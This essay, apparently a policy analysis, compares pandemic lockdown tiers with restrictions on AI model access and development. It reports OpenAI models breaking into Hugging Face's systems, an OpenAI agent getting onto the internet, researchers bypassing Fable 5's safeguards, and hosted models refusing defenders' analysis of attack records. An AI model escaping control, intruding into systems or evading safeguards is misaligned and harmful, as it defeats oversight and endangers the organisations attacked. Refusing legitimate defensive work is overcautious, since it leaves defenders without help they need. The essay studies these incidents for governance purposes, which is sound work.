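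After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, tried in July 2026 to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack. The models they tried refused because the records contained real attack code. Staff finished the job with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called that overstated and said the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities.

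The incident is clearer evidence for giving defenders access than for publishing every new model. GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier but still good enough for the work. Hugging Face recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that security teams keep their own vetted model for work the hosted ones refuse. Commey also suggests an emergency mode in which a provider unlocks its model for identified responders, limits them to one case and reviews the records afterwards.

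## Where the pandemic template fits AI and where it does not

Lockdowns changed how often people met, whereas AI restrictions change who can use a model or how soon a company builds the next one. The table lists these two kinds of AI restriction separately because a pandemic rule may suit one better than the other.

| | Lockdown levels | Limits on access to a model | Limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|
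| What people measure | Cases, hospital admissions, R | Results of capability tests, ways around safeguards, flaws fixed | No agreed measure; proposals include text prediction and the share of research that AI does |
| How soon an effect shows | Nine days to about five weeks | Blocked requests show at once; prevented harm may never show | A halt shows at once; a gain in safety is harder to see |
| What triggers a move | A threshold or ministers' judgement | A company's or government's judgement, often after an incident | An incident, a safety condition or a date |
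| Whom it binds | Everyone in an area | One developer and its users | The developers that agree to it |
| How it leaks | Extra trips, private gatherings, travel between areas | Unauthorised users, bypasses, rival models | Rivals carry on |
| What can change meanwhile | Immunity, vaccines, contact tracing, variants | Software fixes, safeguards, rival models | Safety research, monitoring, training methods |
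| Can it come back? | Yes, though people may comply less | Yes for a hosted model, no for published weights | Yes, but researchers keep what they have learned |

### Where the comparison holds

A partial lockdown that left R above 1 slowed an epidemic without shrinking it. Software repair has a similar turning point, because a backlog of flaws shrinks only if maintainers fix them faster than new reports arrive. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic reported open-source flaws more than six times as fast as maintainers fixed them. Tripling the repair rate would have protected many more users, but the backlog would still have grown. A head start for defenders can also be too short to help much, since even a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to ship a fix in Landolt and colleagues' game.

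In both fields, gaining time does little good unless someone uses it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, credits vaccines with bringing down the global death rate from COVID-19. New Zealand's restrictions held off most infections until people could get vaccinated, though the Royal Commission thought officials had wasted part of that time. In software, for example, the WannaCry attack of 2017 used a flaw that security experts already knew about. Within a day, the malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries and locked files at over a third of Britain's National Health Service trusts. A fix was already available, but it protected only the computers whose owners had installed it.

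A new variant or a new AI model can make a tier's rules inadequate. Delta made New Zealand's unchanged level 3 rules too weak to contain an outbreak, and more capable models could do the same to AI safeguards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. At the new pace, safeguards designed for a year of progress at the old rate would be out of date in just over six months.

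AI progress can also make a measure less able to distinguish between models. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A regulator that had chosen MMLU as its trigger would now get almost the same reading for every new model. By contrast, a hospital admission meant the same thing after the Delta variant began filling hospitals faster.

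### No equivalent of R

R has a natural dividing line at 1, but perplexity, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI proposes for AI, has none. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be. OpenAI suggests basing it on whether people can still monitor what models do, which perplexity does not measure.

Two OpenAI models already show the problem Kaplan raised, that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan still considers perplexity an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be when reinforcement learning begins.

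Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that companies held at such a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models, which would let them advance faster once the limit rose. Infections rebounded after lockdowns too, but from a lower level than before, whereas a company would resume from where it had stopped, with better methods.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three other figures: how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first is closest to R because it bears on whether each model speeds up the creation of the next. But no agreed value separates steady progress from runaway progress, and none of the three measures harm. Anthropic also produces the figures itself, although it plans to have independent evaluators monitor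 them from inside the company.

Health departments published case counts every day, but private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, according to Chatham House. It suggests that outsiders could watch for unusual behaviour through companies' public services, much as financial regulators watch markets. This would miss models that companies use only internally, including the OpenAI agent that got onto the internet in September.

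R was hard to measure too. Two good studies put the effect of England's tier 3 on R at 10% and 23%. But the researchers agreed on what to estimate, and people who want to limit AI development have not yet agreed on an equivalent quantity.

### One user can be enough

Because R is an average, a lockdown can work even if some people ignore it. If one person in ten ignores a rule that would otherwise cut R by 30%, the cut is still roughly 27%. Restrictions on AI work in much the same way against frequent, minor harms such as spam, since blocking 90% of spam prevents about 90% of the nuisance.

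Catastrophic misuse is different because a single success may be enough. Suppose ten people independently want to use a model for an attack that would kill thousands, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. A restriction that keeps out five of them lowers it to 41%, a reduction of little more than a third. If each had only a 1% chance, the same restriction would lower the overall chance from 9.6% to 4.9%, or by nearly half. A partial restriction therefore lowers the risk almost in proportion to the number of attackers it keeps out when each is unlikely to succeed, but by less as models make success easier.

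New Zealand's border quarantine is a better comparison for this kind of danger than England's tiers. One infectious traveller could restart the epidemic, and halving the number of travellers would only have delayed that, so the government quarantined almost all of them.

### Published weights and rival developers

Taking a hosted model offline is easier than imposing a lockdown, because the developer doesn't need millions of people to cooperate. But the developer can't shut down copies run from published or stolen weights. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that a leak or theft could significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond to an AI emergency. They want strong security in place before companies build sufficiently capable models. The order matters more here than it did in the pandemic, because security added after a theft doesn't recover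 the weights, whereas a region could still benefit from contact tracing set up during a lockdown.

Competition makes a restriction harder to keep in place. A country that locked down got much of the benefit itself, because fewer of its people fell ill. A company that pauses alone takes the whole loss, while any gain in safety goes to everyone, including its rivals. OpenAI described its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. Competition also has benefits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

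Some developers are also beyond the reach of any one government. New Zealand could close its border to infections from elsewhere, but a government cannot easily keep out a file that anyone can download. International agreement would help, but the pandemic is a discouraging precedent. Chatham House describes the global response as reactive improvisation, in which the World Health Organization had no enforcement powers and countries put their own vaccine supplies first.

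Chatham House finds a more promising example in the financial crisis of 2007–08, when central banks and finance ministries already had the expertise and authority to act. One of the reforms that followed was a tiered system. Regulators score the world's most important banks, and those that score above a set threshold automatically face closer supervision, planning requirements and a higher capital requirement. Like leading AI developers, and unlike a city's residents, large banks are few, easy to identify and in competition with each other. But the crisis hit all the major economies at once, which gave their governments a common interest. An AI incident that harmed one country and helped its rival might not produce the same cooperation. Poorer countries also had little say in the new banking rules.

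### The earlier debate on COVID-19 and AI risk

In the pandemic's first months, Krakovna (2020) compared the two risks in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. She considered a future in which AI transforms the world gradually. Under the definition she used, world output doubles over four years, growing about 19% a year, before it ever doubles in a single year. Gradual change should let institutions learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is serious.

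Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had experience of SARS, but its lessons applied poorly to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. In March 2020 people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. She concluded that unless institutions improved, gradual progress in AI might not be much safer than a sudden leap, though she called her argument fairly speculative.

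Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, raised three objections. The pandemic brought many new problems, whereas Shah expected the underlying causes of misaligned AI to change little as systems became more powerful. Governments took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions took years. People can also prevent a dangerous AI system from arising, while they cannot prevent every pandemic.

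In the comments on the post, Shah conceded that governments had also failed at problems they already understood, which weakens the first objection. Krakovna replied that mask shortages had been foreseeable, and that safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals could prevent some pandemics. Another commenter thought the pandemic was more like a sudden leap in AI, because gradual progress would be obvious to everyone as AI took over more of the economy. Krakovna doubted that this would produce agreement about the risk, because people with harmless robots at home might conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

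After the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna added mixed evidence. The UK had delayed its lockdown against Alpha because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and Canada and the UK banned some travel when Omicron was already spreading there. But governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. Krakovna took this as a hopeful sign that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one.

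Events in 2026 support parts of both arguments. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview before any attacker was known to have it, which is the kind of prevention Shah had in mind. But some decisions allowed far less time than Shah expected. For example, the US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. OpenAI's experience fits Krakovna's later view. The monitoring it improved after July's break-in caught September's breach quickly, though staff were still slow to stop the run.

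Wasil and colleagues draw more practical lessons from pandemics. The White House has an office that watches for biological threats and makes sure response plans exist, and they propose a similar unit for AI, with auditors inside AI companies and regular emergency drills. Red lines chosen in advance would determine when to activate a plan. Chatham House also wants predefined triggers for emergency powers, which would include temporary restrictions on AI systems and be subject to judicial limits and public scrutiny. It asks developers to build kill switches that shut a system down and "circuit breakers" that divert a model's output when it could seriously help someone cause harm.

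Most of this is about how to start a restriction quickly. Officials could use the same drills to practice ending one, for example by deciding whether a set of test results justifies restoring access to a suspended model.

### Which design rules carry over

Stating each tier's purpose would help in AI as it did in Austin, where everyone could judge the stages by whether intensive care overfilled. The dispute over England's tiers is partly about whether they were meant to slow infections or stop their growth. Anthropic stated a purpose for Project Glasswing, and that purpose implies that the company should give more weight to fixes installed than to flaws found. Stating a purpose helps less when nobody can measure the danger. Officials in Austin could check every morning whether intensive care had room, but a regulator has no comparable way to check whether people remain in control of AI.

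Auckland's last lockdown is a good argument for publishing the conditions for easing restrictions early, since the city had to wait while ministers finished the system that would replace the alert levels. If AI regulators published their conditions early, developers could plan for the end of restrictions. Unlike a virus, however, an AI model can be trained to pass a test, and the gap between open models' results on public and private benchmarks may be evidence of this. A regulator could avoid this problem by publishing the standard a model must meet while keeping the test questions secret.

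The case for spacing the steps comes from England, which left five weeks between two stages of its 2021 reopening and could see the effect of one before taking the next. Anthropic left only a week between expanding Glasswing and releasing Fable 5 to the public, which was too little time to learn much from the expansion. Some evidence about AI does arrive quickly, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days. But nobody knows how long to wait for signs of actual harm. Infected people in Colorado reached hospital after about 13 days, whereas an attacker may prepare for months. Waiting also gives rivals time to catch up.

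Keeping one restriction while lifting another worked well in New Zealand, where a closed border allowed full stadiums. Anthropic followed the same principle with Fable 5 when it gave the public the model's general abilities and kept its classifiers in place. This approach suits hosted models because a developer can block one kind of request without closing the whole service. However, Anthropic's classifiers cover only its own models, while New Zealand's border rules applied to every airline. The classifiers can't stop someone from using an open-weight model that can find the same flaws.

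Auckland also shows the value of being able to tighten restrictions again, since a quick return to level 3 in August 2020 was enough to eliminate the virus a second time. The developer of a hosted model can restrict access even faster, though withdrawing the model does not undo an attack already prepared with it. Once weights are public, the developer can no longer reimpose restrictions, so it should require stronger evidence of safety for publishing them than for any other step.
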